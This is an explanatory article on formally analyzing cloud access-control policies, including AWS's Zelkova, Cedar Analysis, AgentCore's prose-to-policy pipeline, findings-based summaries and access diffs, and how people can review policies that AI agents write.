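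The paper describes Autopilot's policies as about 60% smaller than the developers', but Autopilot's 586 actions are 37% fewer than the developers' 937. About three quarters of that gap comes from a single function, for which the developers granted 339 actions and Autopilot granted 70. Three functions account for 585 of Claude's 814 actions. Filieri and colleagues attribute Claude's larger total to wildcards that cover a whole service, such as `bedrock-agentcore:*`, which expands to 148 actions. A few wildcards account for much of the total, as they did in the applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured.

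Only one function failed with both methods, and the reasons differed. Autopilot left out the permission to read a stored setting because the code requested the setting through a helper library. Claude included the permission but wrongly guessed that the setting's name would contain `ConfigParameter`, and the function failed in four of five trials.

Testing an application reveals only permissions that are missing or too narrow, because AWS refuses the requests they fail to cover, while unnecessary permissions cause no error. A coding agent that edits a policy until the application runs therefore gets an error message for every missing permission but none for a wildcard that is far too wide. The errors left for the overseer to find are mostly excess permissions.

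### Scores without a reference policy

Some high scores are weak evidence that a policy is right. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), a model converts an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and an organization's written policies into Cedar. A program then checks the Cedar code for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and another model judges whether the rules match the text.

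Mondl and colleagues tested Cedar policies based on 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. Another team had written the rules with a model's help and coded 23 of them by hand. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of agents at work, their policies would have blocked 253 of the 259 recordings of ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to change a record. They attribute their high block rates to covering more of the 88 rules than the hand-coded version did.

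But a policy that denied every change would have blocked all 259. The two rules that were triggered most often require the agent to restate which patient it means and to get confirmation before changing anything. Those rules may be sensible, but without a correct verdict for each recording, the count doesn't show which refusals were justified. Some of the blocking also came from rules that a model had copied from the other team's code rather than from the written policy. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may turn protection off altogether if the rules are too narrow.

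Sample requests pose a similar problem when a model repairs a policy. In *CloudFix*, Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) collected 282 faulty policies that users had posted on an AWS forum. For each, they generated a list of requests that a repaired policy should allow or deny. A solver identified the statements responsible for each wrong decision, and a model used this information to rewrite the policy, with up to five attempts.

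| Requests on the list | Fully repaired, model alone | Fully repaired, with the solver's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

The solver's diagnosis clearly helped with lists of up to 30 requests. A policy counted as "fully repaired" if it decided every request on the list correctly, so some of the 84.0% repaired with ten-request lists may still decide other requests wrongly. The low figure for 50 requests may overstate the difficulty of real repairs, because the program that generated the lists reversed the expected decision on some requests, and a longer list could contain more of these arbitrary exceptions. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and current models would probably do better.

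Some of the failed repairs left out an explicit denial. Others dropped a condition that limited access to certain network addresses, or replaced the intended user with an account's root identity.

### How AgentCore turns prose into rules

AWS sells a pipeline of this kind as part of AgentCore Policy, the service that checks an agent's tool calls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how it works. An administrator states in plain language which tools an agent may use and when, and a model translates this into Cedar. A program builds a schema from the tool descriptions, and a validator checks that the policy refers only to tools and inputs that exist.

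A policy analyzer then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. One of AWS's examples allows refunds only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum, which can never be true. Another allows a discount if the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which is always true. The model uses the findings to correct its draft. When the administrator puts the policies into force, the analyzer also checks them together for conflicts and redundant rules.

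AWS reports that this feedback significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures. The checks are also generic, as Vatsa and colleagues note in the AutoCedar paper. These checks catch rules that would be suspicious in almost any policy, whereas AutoCedar compares a policy with approved requirements. If an administrator asks for a refund limit of $500 and the model writes $5,000, the rule still passes the generic checks because it is valid, possible to satisfy and free of conflicts.

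The overseer has to catch that error. According to AWS's *PolicyGenerationAsset*, the service returns each draft with the part of the request it came from, so that the user can compare the two. It deletes drafts after seven days unless someone turns them into policies. By default, it does not create a policy if the analyzer reports a problem, but AWS has a setting that ignores all findings.

In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source policy language whose rules can depend on what an agent has already done, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Existing Cedar policies work in it unchanged. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AgentCore splits a whole document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express, such as a ban on weekend transfers,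 because the language can't determine the day of the week. A model translates the rest, and a compiler checks the syntax and names and sends any errors back to the model.

The worked examples in that post, which concern a bank's customer-service agent, show how much can depend on unnoticed choices in translation. One rule blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The model's version adds up attempted transfers, including any that were refused. AWS calls this the safer reading. It also means one mistyped and refused request for $60,000 would block every other transfer in that session for the next 12 hours.

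Another rule forbids transfers unless the agent has verified the caller's identity within the previous 15 minutes. The model wrote this as a permit rule with a condition. This works on its own because Dogwood denies anything that no rule permits. But if someone later adds another rule that permits transfers, unverified ones will go through. A forbid rule with the same exception would still block them. AWS warns that validation can't confirm that a policy means what its author intended, and leaves that judgment to the document's owner.

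### Which errors would a reader miss?

The examples of excess access in these papers fall into four types.

| Error | What the person wanted | What the policy allows |
|---|---|---|
| Name pattern too broad | files in `project-data/` | everything whose name begins with `project-` |
| Generalization from examples | the buckets for logs and backups | any bucket with "log" or "backup" in its name |
| Missing condition | downloads of tracks not under embargo | downloads of any track |
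| Vocabulary too coarse | downloads by members of this band | downloads by members of any band |

None of these experiments measured how often readers miss each type of error, but the way the errors appear in a policy gives some indication. An overseer can find a missing condition by looking for the rule that implements each requirement. Reading the policy alone is much less likely to reveal the omission, because every rule in it may be correct.

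An overseer can see a pattern in the policy, but has to know what other resources exist to judge whether it is too broad. A pattern that matches any bucket with "log" in its name also matches `catalog-orders` and `blog-drafts`, and an overseer who doesn't know that the company has such buckets has little reason to object. When an AI generalizes from examples, the mistake is probably harder to spot than a stray `project-*`, because the rule repeats the words of the request.

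The vocabulary error is likely the easiest to miss. In the AutoCedar example, one possible schema gives each user a role, and the rule becomes `principal.role == "band member"`. This reads almost exactly like the requirement that band members may download tracks, so comparing the two sentence by sentence wouldn't reveal the error. Sample requests and a solver wouldn't reveal it either, because no request or policy written in that schema can distinguish one band's members from another's.

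An overseer would have to notice the problem in the schema, which a person asked to approve a policy may never see. AutoCedar submits the schema for approval before anything else. In AgentCore, a program derives the schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools, so if the download tool's input doesn't identify the band, a rule can't check whether it is the user's own band.

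## What can an automated policy analyzer prove?

A policy analyzer can prove that a policy never allows a certain kind of request, even when infinitely many requests of that kind are possible. It can also prove that two policies allow exactly the same requests.

### How a policy becomes a formula

The analyzer first turns the policy into a formula with a variable for each part of a request: p for the principal, a for the action, r for the resource, and others for circumstances such as the network address. Each rule becomes a series of tests on these variables, and a request matches the rule only if it passes them all. If a rule lists several actions, a request passes the action test if its action is on the list.

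Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described this translation in 2018 in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, which introduced AWS's analyzer, Zelkova. They write a rule S as

$$[\![S]\!]=\Big(\bigvee_{v\in P(S)}p=v\Big)\wedge\Big(\bigvee_{v\in A(S)}a=v\Big)\wedge\Big(\bigvee_{v\in R(S)}r=v\Big)\wedge\Big(\bigwedge_{O\in C(S)}[\![O]\!]\Big)$$

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and the large versions join a whole list. P(S), A(S) and R(S) are the principals, actions and resources that the rule lists, and C(S) is its conditions. With ¬ for "not", the policy as a whole is

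$$\Big(\bigvee_{S\in \mathrm{Allow}}[\![S]\!]\Big)\wedge\neg\Big(\bigvee_{S\in \mathrm{Deny}}[\![S]\!]\Big)$$

A request makes this formula true if at least one allow rule matches it and no deny rule does.

The musician's storage policy is short enough to translate by hand. Let G mean "the action is `s3:GetObject`", M mean "the resource matches `mp3s/A1/*.mp3`", and L mean "the resource matches `lyrics/A1/*.txt`". The allow rule covers every principal and every resource, so only the action test remains, and the rule is simply G. The deny rule covers reading anything outside the two patterns, which is G ∧ ¬(M ∨ L). The policy is therefore

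$$\begin{aligned}&G\wedge\neg\big(G\wedge\neg(M\vee L)\big)\\ =\;&G\wedge(\neg G\vee M\vee L)\\ =\;&G\wedge(M\vee L)\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows because "not both" means at least one of the two is false. In the third line, ¬G drops out because G has to be true anyway. The third line no longer has a double negative, and it is the formula for the one-rule policy the musician could have written. With Resource instead of NotResource, the result would have been G ∧ ¬(M ∨ L).

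The solver also needs a precise meaning for each pattern. For `mp3s/A1/*.mp3`, Zelkova tests whether the name starts with `mp3s/A1/` and ends in `.mp3`. This method can wrongly accept a name when the two ends overlap. For example, `abc` starts with `ab` and ends in `bc`, but it doesn't match `ab*bc`, which needs two separate b's. Zelkova adds a test to exclude such names. For patterns with more than two asterisks, or with a question mark (which stands for exactly one character), it uses regular expressions, a more general notation for text patterns.

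Zelkova treats network addresses as strings of bits. A condition that limits access to `11.22.33.0/24` fixes the first 24 bits of the address, and `11.22.0.0/16` fixes only the first 16. The first 16 bits are the same in both, so the solver can prove that any address that meets the first condition also meets the second.

### What a solver can answer

An SMT solver only checks whether a formula can be true, but many questions about policies can be expressed that way. In the table, P is the musician's finished policy and Q is the one-rule version.

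| Question | Can this be true? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the musician's first draft allow anything? | G ∧ ¬G | No, so it allows nothing |
| Can the public read anything in `contracts/`? | P ∧ (r starts with `contracts/`) | No |
| Can the public read anything in `mp3s/A1/unreleased/`? | P ∧ (r starts with `mp3s/A1/unreleased/`) | Yes, for example `mp3s/A1/unreleased/demo.mp3` |
| Does P allow anything that Q denies? | P ∧ ¬Q | No |
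| Does Q allow anything that P denies? | Q ∧ ¬P | No |

The last two answers together prove that P and Q are equivalent. If Q ∧ ¬P could be true but P ∧ ¬Q could not, Q would be more permissive than P.

Backes and colleagues give an example from a university course. One policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Another lets everyone read everything in the course folder, but denies students the answers. Zelkova can prove that the second policy allows everything the first one does. The second is also more permissive, because its deny rule covers only students, so the public can read the answers.

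An organization can also write a security requirement as a policy and use it as an upper limit, so administrators don't have to learn a separate language for requirements. Suppose the university wants people to read course files only from its own network. An administrator writes a policy that allows reading from that network and allows every other action from anywhere. If Zelkova proves that the real policy is no more permissive than this one, nobody can read the files from outside the network.

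### Proof compared with testing

Developers more often check a policy by trying sample requests. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how this can fail in a photo-sharing application. The original rule, written in Cedar, lets people view photos they own, as well as any image file that isn't private. A developer splits it into three rules to make it easier to read. One permits owners to view their photos, one permits everyone to view image files, and one forbids viewing private files.

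| Request | Original | Three rules |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger views a public photo | allowed | allowed |
| A stranger views a private photo | denied | denied |
| An owner views their own public photo | allowed | allowed |
| An owner views their own private photo | allowed | denied |

A developer who tried only the first three requests would think the change was harmless. Cedar Analysis, AWS's open-source analyzer for Cedar, compares the two versions on every possible request and reports that the new one is less permissive. The forbid rule overrides the owner's permission. If the developer instead makes privacy an exception to the image rule, the analyzer proves that the versions are equivalent.

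A careful tester might have thought of the fourth request, but the number of combinations grows quickly as a policy gains rules and conditions. Backes and colleagues report that people who tried to list every possible request soon found the task unmanageable.

### Zelkova's speed and limits

The wildcards in AWS policies make the problem PSPACE-complete in general. Roughly, this means a computer can solve it with a reasonable amount of memory, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Most real questions are much easier than the worst case. Backes and colleagues timed Zelkova on a million randomly chosen questions, and it answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds.

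Zelkova runs three solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. Two of them, Z3 and CVC4, are general-purpose solvers. The third, Z3Automata, is AWS's own extension of Z3 for complicated text patterns. In a million checks where the formula could be true, Z3Automata was the fastest only 525 times, but often the other two would never have finished. For example, neither Z3 nor CVC4 could determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. (None does.)

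Researchers outside AWS have run into the same problem. In *CloudSec*, Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues (2023) applied a similar translation to Tapis, a computing platform for scientists. For one project, they analyzed more than 3,000 policies and proved that only users with a particular role could read or write files in a protected directory. They needed two solvers. In one test, Z3 hung when asked whether every path that starts with `/sys1` also starts with `/`, but cvc5 proved it. In another, cvc5 hung and Z3 succeeded. Solvers can therefore fail on questions that are trivial for a person, and it is hard to predict which ones.

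Zelkova returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or the policy contains something it can't handle. The policy could then be safe or unsafe, so if a tool displayed "unknown" as a pass, a pass would no longer mean that the policy had been proved safe.

In 2018, Zelkova answered between a few million and tens of millions of questions a day. Its answers determined, for example, whether the S3 website labeled a bucket public. By 2026 it answered a billion a day, according to *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026). These numbers show that the method is fast enough for everyday use, but they are weak evidence that it helps people understand policies, because AWS services generate many of the questions automatically when they scan accounts or detect a change.

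### Analyzing several policies together

Zelkova analyzes one policy at a time, and its separate answers aren't always enough to work out what AWS will do. The earlier example of the role Ace, in account 111, and the bucket Photo, in account 222, shows why. Ace's own policy allows the read in both of these cases:

| Bucket's policy | Ace's policy allows the read? | Bucket's policy allows Ace the read? | AWS's decision |
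|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | no | denied |
| Grants the read to account 111 | yes | no | allowed |

The separate answers are the same in both rows, but the decisions differ. No rule for combining the answers could get both cases right.

Barnett and colleagues solve this in a tool called IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer by evaluating the bucket's policy twice. The first time, the requester is Ace, and the second time, it is account 111 as a whole. Leaving out explicit denials, AWS allows the request if

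$$\mathrm{Allow}_{\text{role}}(\text{Ace})\wedge\big(\mathrm{Allow}_{\text{bucket}}(\text{Ace})\vee \mathrm{Allow}_{\text{bucket}}(111)\big)$$

Each term in this formula is itself a Zelkova formula, and the solver handles them together as a single formula. The analyzer can therefore answer questions about what several policies together permit, including limits set for a whole organization. Amazon uses it to find every identity that can reach certain sensitive data. Another internal tool uses it to check whether proposed changes to organization-wide limits would allow access that nobody should have or block access that applications need, before the changes take effect.

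The extra accuracy adds little time. Barnett and colleagues found that the analyzer answered 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds. In 2025 the analyzer was an internal service that handled about two million requests a week, and AWS was still building tools to let customers use it.

The evidence that the model is accurate comes from tests rather than a proof. Roughly 1,500 test cases covered how policies of different types combine, and Barnett and colleagues relied on Zelkova to interpret each single policy correctly. AWS has proved the correctness of its new authorization engine, the program that decides live requests, and has compared it with quadrillions of past decisions. That makes the engine more trustworthy, but the analyzer is a different program.

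### Why Cedar is easier to analyze

AWS built Zelkova for an existing policy language, but it designed the Cedar language and its analysis together. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* how they kept questions about Cedar policies decidable, meaning that some method always finishes with a correct yes or no.

The policy language leaves out general loops and anything that would let a policy change data as it runs. It allows only a few simple operations for arithmetic and text matching, and a policy can search only through sets and groups. The schema gives every attribute a type, such as text or a 64-bit whole number, which determines exactly how the translator represents it in the formula.

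Groups were harder to handle because membership can be nested. In Cedar, a user can belong to a team, which can belong to another team, but no team can belong to itself, even indirectly. This rule isn't built into a solver, so if someone checks whether teams A and B can each be inside the other, the solver will answer yes and return a circular arrangement that could never exist. Adding a statement that no team contains itself would exclude such arrangements, but statements about "every team" make the problem undecidable, and the solver may run out of time or return "unknown".

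Cutler and colleagues noticed that a policy can look up only a limited number of users, teams and resources, however many the application stores. They therefore add the restrictions only for the ones the policy can look up, which in the example are A and B. This is enough to rule out the false answer, and it keeps the problem decidable.

This kind of analysis requires a less powerful language. Rego, a widely used alternative, lets policy writers define their own hierarchies and ways of combining rules. It builds on Datalog, a language for which equivalence is undecidable, so no analyzer can determine for every pair of Rego policies whether they do the same thing. Cutler and colleagues tested their translation on three example applications, where translating and answering a question took an average of 75.1 milliseconds.

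Even for a simple language like Cedar, the translation into a formula has to handle errors correctly. A Cedar policy can cause an error, for instance if a calculation produces a number that is too large. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine then ignores that policy and decides the request from the others, so a forbid rule that causes an error does not block that request. The formula has to represent "error" as a third possible result, because treating an error in a forbid rule as a match would make the analyzer report some allowed requests as denied.

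### Which parts have a machine-checked proof?

A mistake in the translation could make an analyzer "prove" something false. When Cutler and colleagues published their paper in 2024, they had proved the translation correct by hand and were still working on a computer-checkable proof. AWS released Cedar Analysis in June 2025 with the finished proofs, written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

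Torlak, who works at AWS, describes the proofs and extends them to the other parts of the analyzer. One part, which needed its own proof, converts the solver's answer into a concrete counterexample. That answer may include infinitely many users and groups, and some groups that are irrelevant to the counterexample may contain themselves. The converter removes these and keeps a finite example that a real application could store.

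| Part | Reason to trust it |
|---|---|
| Translation of Cedar rules into formulas | Proof checked in Lean |
| Encoding of how permit and forbid rules combine | Proof checked in Lean |
| Restrictions on groups | Proof checked in Lean |
| Conversion of the solver's answer into a counterexample | Proof checked in Lean |
| The SMT solver | Assumed correct |
| The analyzer AWS runs in production, written in Rust | Daily comparison with the Lean version on random inputs |
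| The engine that decides live requests, also in Rust | Comparison with a proved Lean model on random inputs |

Writing the proofs took 505 hours, compared with 158 for the code they cover, and exposed subtle bugs in how the translation simplified formulas and handled errors. With the proofs done, Torlak built and verified five analyses in one working day. Two check whether a set of policies allows every request or denies every request. The other three compare two sets, checking whether they are equivalent, whether one allows every request the other allows, and whether they have no allowed requests in common.

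The last two rows of the table depend on random testing, so AWS slightly overstates the guarantee in *Introducing Cedar Analysis* when it says that the proofs ensure that results exactly match how policies behave in production. The extensive tests had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024, but they can still miss a rare difference. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) makes this criticism of Cedar and concludes that its design still requires trust, only in a different place. The paper proposes generating the enforcement code directly from a proved specification, which closes the gap between the proofs and the production code but works only for a narrower range of policies.

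The solver's result is easier to check when it finds a counterexample than when it finds none. A counterexample is a specific request, so anyone can run it against the policy and see whether the engine allows it. When the solver reports that none exists, an overseer has no request to try and has to trust the solver's search.

### What soundness and completeness mean

An analysis is sound if, whenever it reports that a property holds, the property holds for every possible request. An unsound analysis can report that a dangerous policy is safe. An analysis is complete if, whenever it reports that a property fails, some request violates that property. Without completeness, it can raise false alarms. Torlak describes Zelkova as sound but not complete, and proves that the Cedar analyses are both sound and complete, assuming the solver is correct.

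The soundness theorem for the simplest analysis, which checks whether policies deny everything, shows exactly what such a proof covers. Let C be the policies and let E contain every situation that fits the schema. Each situation ε consists of a request and a full set of stored users, resources and groups. Then

$$\mathrm{verifyDeniesAll}(C,E)=\text{proved}\ \Longrightarrow\ \forall\varepsilon\in E:\ \mathrm{isAuthorized}(C,\varepsilon)=\text{false}$$

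The theorem also requires each situation to be well formed, which means that no group contains itself and that everything the policies refer to exists.

Suppose an analyzer proves that only band members and the producer can download tracks from the musician's web app. The proof covers every user and track the app could store, including ones nobody has created yet. It doesn't cover policies the overseer left out of the analysis, or establish that the app's list of band members is right.

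Because the analyzer covers every situation the schema permits, its counterexample may involve one the organization would never create, such as a fan who is also the producer. The analyzer is correct to report it, but the overseer has to decide whether it matters.

### Are formal guarantees necessary?

Some specialists doubt that policies need this much mathematics. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (2022) was a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec by a UCLA undergraduate researcher who was also interning at a security startup. Because Zelkova wasn't directly available to some customers, the speaker and colleagues built a simplified version that uses an SMT solver to compare how permissive two policies are. According to the abstract, working through examples led to the view that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The speaker still encouraged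 organizations to adopt such tools while being realistic about their value.

Zelkova's statistics give this view some support. Backes and colleagues report that, in their experience, when no request can satisfy a formula, the reason has always been a conflict between simple text tests. In the remaining checks, the specialized solver for complicated patterns was fastest only about once in 2,000. An ordinary program that handled prefixes, suffixes and deny-overrides might therefore answer most of the questions Zelkova receives.

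Many of the simpler checkers in use search a policy's text for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard in the principal element, without working out what the policy means. Backes and colleagues give an example that is difficult for these checkers. One policy lets anyone send messages to a queue, provided the message comes from a source called `mytopic`. A second policy is the same except that its condition begins with `ForAllValues`. With that prefix, the condition also passes when a request names no source, so anyone can send messages to the queue. A checker that flags every wildcard principal would raise a false alarm about the first policy. One that accepts wildcards with a source condition would fail to flag the open access in the second.

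A programmer could fix this with a special rule for `ForAllValues`. Conditions that end in `IfExists` also pass when the information is missing, so they would need a rule too. Zelkova's developers also had to define each of these operators, but then the solver could handle any combination of them.

It is also hard to judge whether an edit makes a policy stricter or looser. In AWS's post on AgentCore, one rule allows a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. An edit narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new version allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. A pattern checker could recognize that adding a condition to an exception loosens a policy, but it couldn't determine whether another rule blocks those orders anyway.

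The hardest change for pattern matching to catch is one that leaves the policy's text the same. Cutler and colleagues describe an application for sharing code in which a single rule covers two actions, writing to a repository and sorting its reports. A developer replaces it with two rules, one for each action, and the two versions are equivalent. Cedar lets a schema place one action under another. If someone adds a new action under "write", the original rule covers it and the replacements don't, so the versions are no longer equivalent. A checker that reads only the policies would give the same result before and after the change to the schema.

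Pattern matching can detect some conditions that are always true or always false, although AWS says it can't. A short program could catch AWS's own example, a discount for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100. Pattern matching works for mistakes somebody has anticipated, but a solver is more useful for finding unexpected interactions between rules and, above all, for comparing two versions of a policy.

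These examples don't show how often such interactions occur in practice. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications that Cedar's developers published and found possible mistakes in three. The mistakes were redundant rules and rules that had no effect because another rule already covered them. Removing such rules doesn't change what a policy allows, so the finding is weak evidence that the applications were at risk. The AWS papers don't report how many dangerous policies a good pattern checker would miss, a number that would settle the dispute.

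The talk also pointed out that a proof is only as useful as the requirement it checks, and that broad requirements are hard to write as policy comparisons. Just to restrict reading, the university's administrator had to explicitly allow every other action. A requirement such as "outsiders can't reach customer data" would take much more work, because someone has to specify who counts as an outsider and which resources hold the data.

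Customers can now run custom policy checks in AWS's IAM Access Analyzer. In July 2024, AWS added a check that determines whether a policy grants public access, so customers no longer have to write that requirement themselves. For requirements specific to one organization, such as a $500 refund limit, someone still has to supply the right number. If a model mistakenly writes $5,000 in both the policy and the requirement, the analyzer will prove that the policy meets the requirement.

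## How is a proof turned into a summary or an access diff that a person can read?

A policy analyzer can prove that the public can't read the musician's contracts, but only if someone asks about the contracts. An overseer who doesn't know that an asterisk covers subfolders has no reason to ask about the unreleased demos, and correct answers to other questions won't reveal that the demos are public. Several tools therefore use logic to describe what a policy allows, so the overseer doesn't have to guess what to ask.

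The AWS console shows a simpler kind of summary. According to AWS's *Policy summary (list of services)* (2025), it lists the services in a policy under "Explicit deny" or "Allow", with the level of access, the resources and any conditions. This reorganizes the rules but doesn't work out how they combine. For the musician's policy, the table would show reading from S3 as allowed in one part and denied in another, and the reader would have to subtract the denied access from the allowed access. A computed summary is a short description of a policy's effective scope that a program derives from the policy's logic, so the reader doesn't have to do this subtraction.

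### Findings about who has access

*Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, stratified predicate abstraction, for answering "who has access?" rather than "is this policy correct?" The method produces a list of findings, each of which describes a group of requests. IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019, is built on this method.

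A list of single requests would be useless, because there are 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible addresses in the newer internet format alone. But a policy distinguishes between very few of them. Here is a two-rule policy, simplified from one in the paper:

- Allow any request from network A or network B.
- Deny requests from network B unless the requester belongs to organization 1.

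The policy names two networks and one organization, and it makes no distinction among the rest. Every possible request therefore falls into one of six groups:

| Request comes from | Member of organization 1 | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | allowed | allowed |
| Network B | allowed | denied |
| Any other network | denied | denied |

A program could ask Zelkova about each group and report the three that the policy allows. That would be correct but longer than necessary, because the organization doesn't matter on network A. The number of groups also multiplies with every field a policy mentions. The stratified method starts with the broadest possible statement and narrows it only when it has to:

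1. "Everyone has access." Zelkova looks for an allowed request that no narrower statement would cover, which here means one from another network by someone outside organization 1. There is none, so the program replaces the statement with three narrower ones, about network A, network B and organization 1.
2. "Anyone on network A has access." The policy allows people outside organization 1 to use network A, so this statement becomes a finding.
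3. "Anyone on network B has access." The policy denies people outside organization 1, so the program narrows the statement to members of organization 1 on network B.
4. "Any member of organization 1 has access." The policy denies members on other networks, so this statement is also too broad. Its narrower versions are either covered by the first finding or already waiting for a check.
5. "Members of organization 1 on network B have access." This is true and can't be narrowed, so it becomes the second finding.

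The overseer sees two statements, "anyone on network A" and "members of organization 1 on network B", with no denials or exceptions to work through.

Backes and colleagues require the findings to be sound, precise and compact. They are sound if they cover every request the policy allows:

$$\mathrm{Allow}(P)\subseteq F_1\cup F_2\cup\dots\cup F_n$$

Here P is the policy and each F is the set of requests that one finding describes. If the findings are sound, an overseer can judge them one at a time, because the whole policy is acceptable if each finding is. An overseer can't judge rules one at a time, since a deny rule can change the effect of an allow rule elsewhere. The findings are compact if removing any of them would leave some requests undescribed.

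A precise finding may include denied requests. It only has to contain at least one allowed request that no narrower finding would cover. For example, the third rule of the paper's policy allows anyone in organization 2, which produces the finding "anyone in organization 2", even though the deny rule blocks those people on network B. Backes and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, although their main text says that the policy grants access if and only if a request fits one of the findings. Overstating access is the safer error in a security review, but an overseer who wants to know whether organization 2's staff can work from network B would get the wrong answer.

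Wildcards can make the overstatement much larger. In *Automated Analysis of AWS Access Control*, a talk on behalf of AWS, Gacek (2020) shows a policy that allows two named organizations and any organization whose ID starts with `o-78`. The summary is a single finding that everybody has access. This isn't true, but whoever writes the policy can't know who will hold every ID that starts with `o-78`, so the warning is probably useful.

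Gacek also contrasts the method with traditional verification, in which someone must first write a formal requirement and the machine then returns yes or no. With findings, the machine writes the statements and people decide whether each one describes what they want. In Access Analyzer, a user archives the findings that describe intended access and edits the policy to remove unintended access. The service then analyzes the new version and marks findings that no longer apply as resolved.

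For their evaluation, Backes and colleagues randomly selected 1,387 policies from those in use and kept the 165 with at least ten possible findings. The median length was 91 lines, and the longest policy had 810. For 64% of these policies, the program reported no more than a fifth of the possible findings, and for 85% it reported no more than half. It took under 430 milliseconds per finding for every policy except one, which took about 2.3 seconds.

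The program is impressively fast, but the ratios only compare the list's length with the size of the program's own search space. A policy with 1,000 possible findings could meet the one-fifth mark with a list of 200, which few people would read carefully. But 88% of the policies in the original sample had fewer than ten possible findings, so long lists may be uncommon.

AWS now offers three kinds of finding. External findings show access by the public or by other accounts. Internal findings show which users and roles in an organization can reach critical data, which the analyzer determines by evaluating several policies together. Unused-access findings show permissions that nobody has used, so they depend on activity records as well as the policies.

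### Access diffs

When an agent edits an existing policy, the overseer usually sees a text diff, which marks the characters that changed. An access diff shows which requests the edit newly allows and which it no longer allows.

Suppose the musician asks an agent to release a second album, and the agent changes one character, from `mp3s/A1/*.mp3` to `mp3s/A*/*.mp3`. The edit is in the deny rule's NotResource list, so a reader could easily think that it blocks more files. As before, let G mean "the action is `s3:GetObject`", and let M and L mean that the resource matches the original song pattern or the lyrics pattern. Let N mean that it matches the new song pattern. The old policy is G ∧ (M ∨ L) and the new one is G ∧ (N ∨ L), so the access diff is

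$$\begin{aligned}\text{new and not old:}\quad & G\wedge N\wedge\neg M\\ \text{old and not new:}\quad & G\wedge M\wedge\neg N\end{aligned}$$

Every name that matches M also matches N, because the new asterisk can stand for `1`. The second formula can therefore never be true, so nobody loses access. The first formula covers every name outside `mp3s/A1/` that starts with `mp3s/A`, has a slash somewhere after that, and ends in `.mp3`. The newly allowed requests include reading `mp3s/A2/single.mp3`, which the musician wanted, and reading `mp3s/Archive/unreleased/demo.mp3`. If a tool shows only the first example the solver finds, the overseer may see the harmless one and approve the change.

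The idea of an access diff is at least two decades old. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) imagine a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the edit changed. Few organizations have formal requirements to check the new policy against, so Fisler and colleagues built change-impact analysis into a tool, Margrave, which compares the old and new policies directly.

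Margrave represents each policy as a decision diagram, a branching chart of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the requester a student?", in which each path ends in a decision. To compare two policies, it merges their diagrams so that each path ends in both policies' decisions, then picks out the paths where those decisions differ. For a working conference-management program whose policy involved 50 such questions, the comparison took two milliseconds.

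In Fisler and colleagues' main example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight newly permitted kinds of request, four of which involve students' final grades. Fisler and colleagues say a vigilant user would notice the error at once, since teaching assistants shouldn't affect final grades. After the university corrects the policy, the list contains only requests involving internal grades.

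Fisler and colleagues didn't test Margrave's access diff on users, and the output was hard to read. Each change was a row of ones and zeros, such as `00101001 N->P`, with a key to explain the columns. The eight rows in their example could be summarized in one sentence, "teaching assistants can now view and assign both kinds of grade", but Margrave listed every case twice, once for assistants who are also students and once for those who aren't. The researchers called the raw output "not yet refined enough for end-users" and suggested using it as input to a graphical interface.

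AWS sells a much shorter form of access diff. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* describes a check that compares an existing policy with an updated one and returns PASS or FAIL. PASS means the update allows nothing new, and FAIL means it "might" allow something new. The result also includes reasons that can point to particular policy statements, and *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains that the console highlights a statement that grants new access. The musician would get a warning about the agent's edit and a statement to check, but would still have to work out that the archive is now public.

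AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* walks through an example in which the old policy lets users start and stop only the servers tagged with their own name. The new version drops that condition and fails the check against the old one. A team can also check a policy against an upper limit, like the one on the university's course files, which is useful when an agent-written policy has no earlier version. The limit in the walkthrough forbids only handing certain sensitive roles to an AWS service. When a developer proposes a change that would allow this, the failure appears as a comment on the proposal, where the overseer will see it.

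The check detects only added access, so an edit that locks everyone out passes. An overseer could find lost access by submitting the two policies in reverse order. The check also compares the two policies in isolation, so other policies in the account may already allow the "new" requests or block them. Huawei Cloud's *Checking New Access Granted by Policies* describes a similar check, which doesn't work on policies that contain only deny statements.

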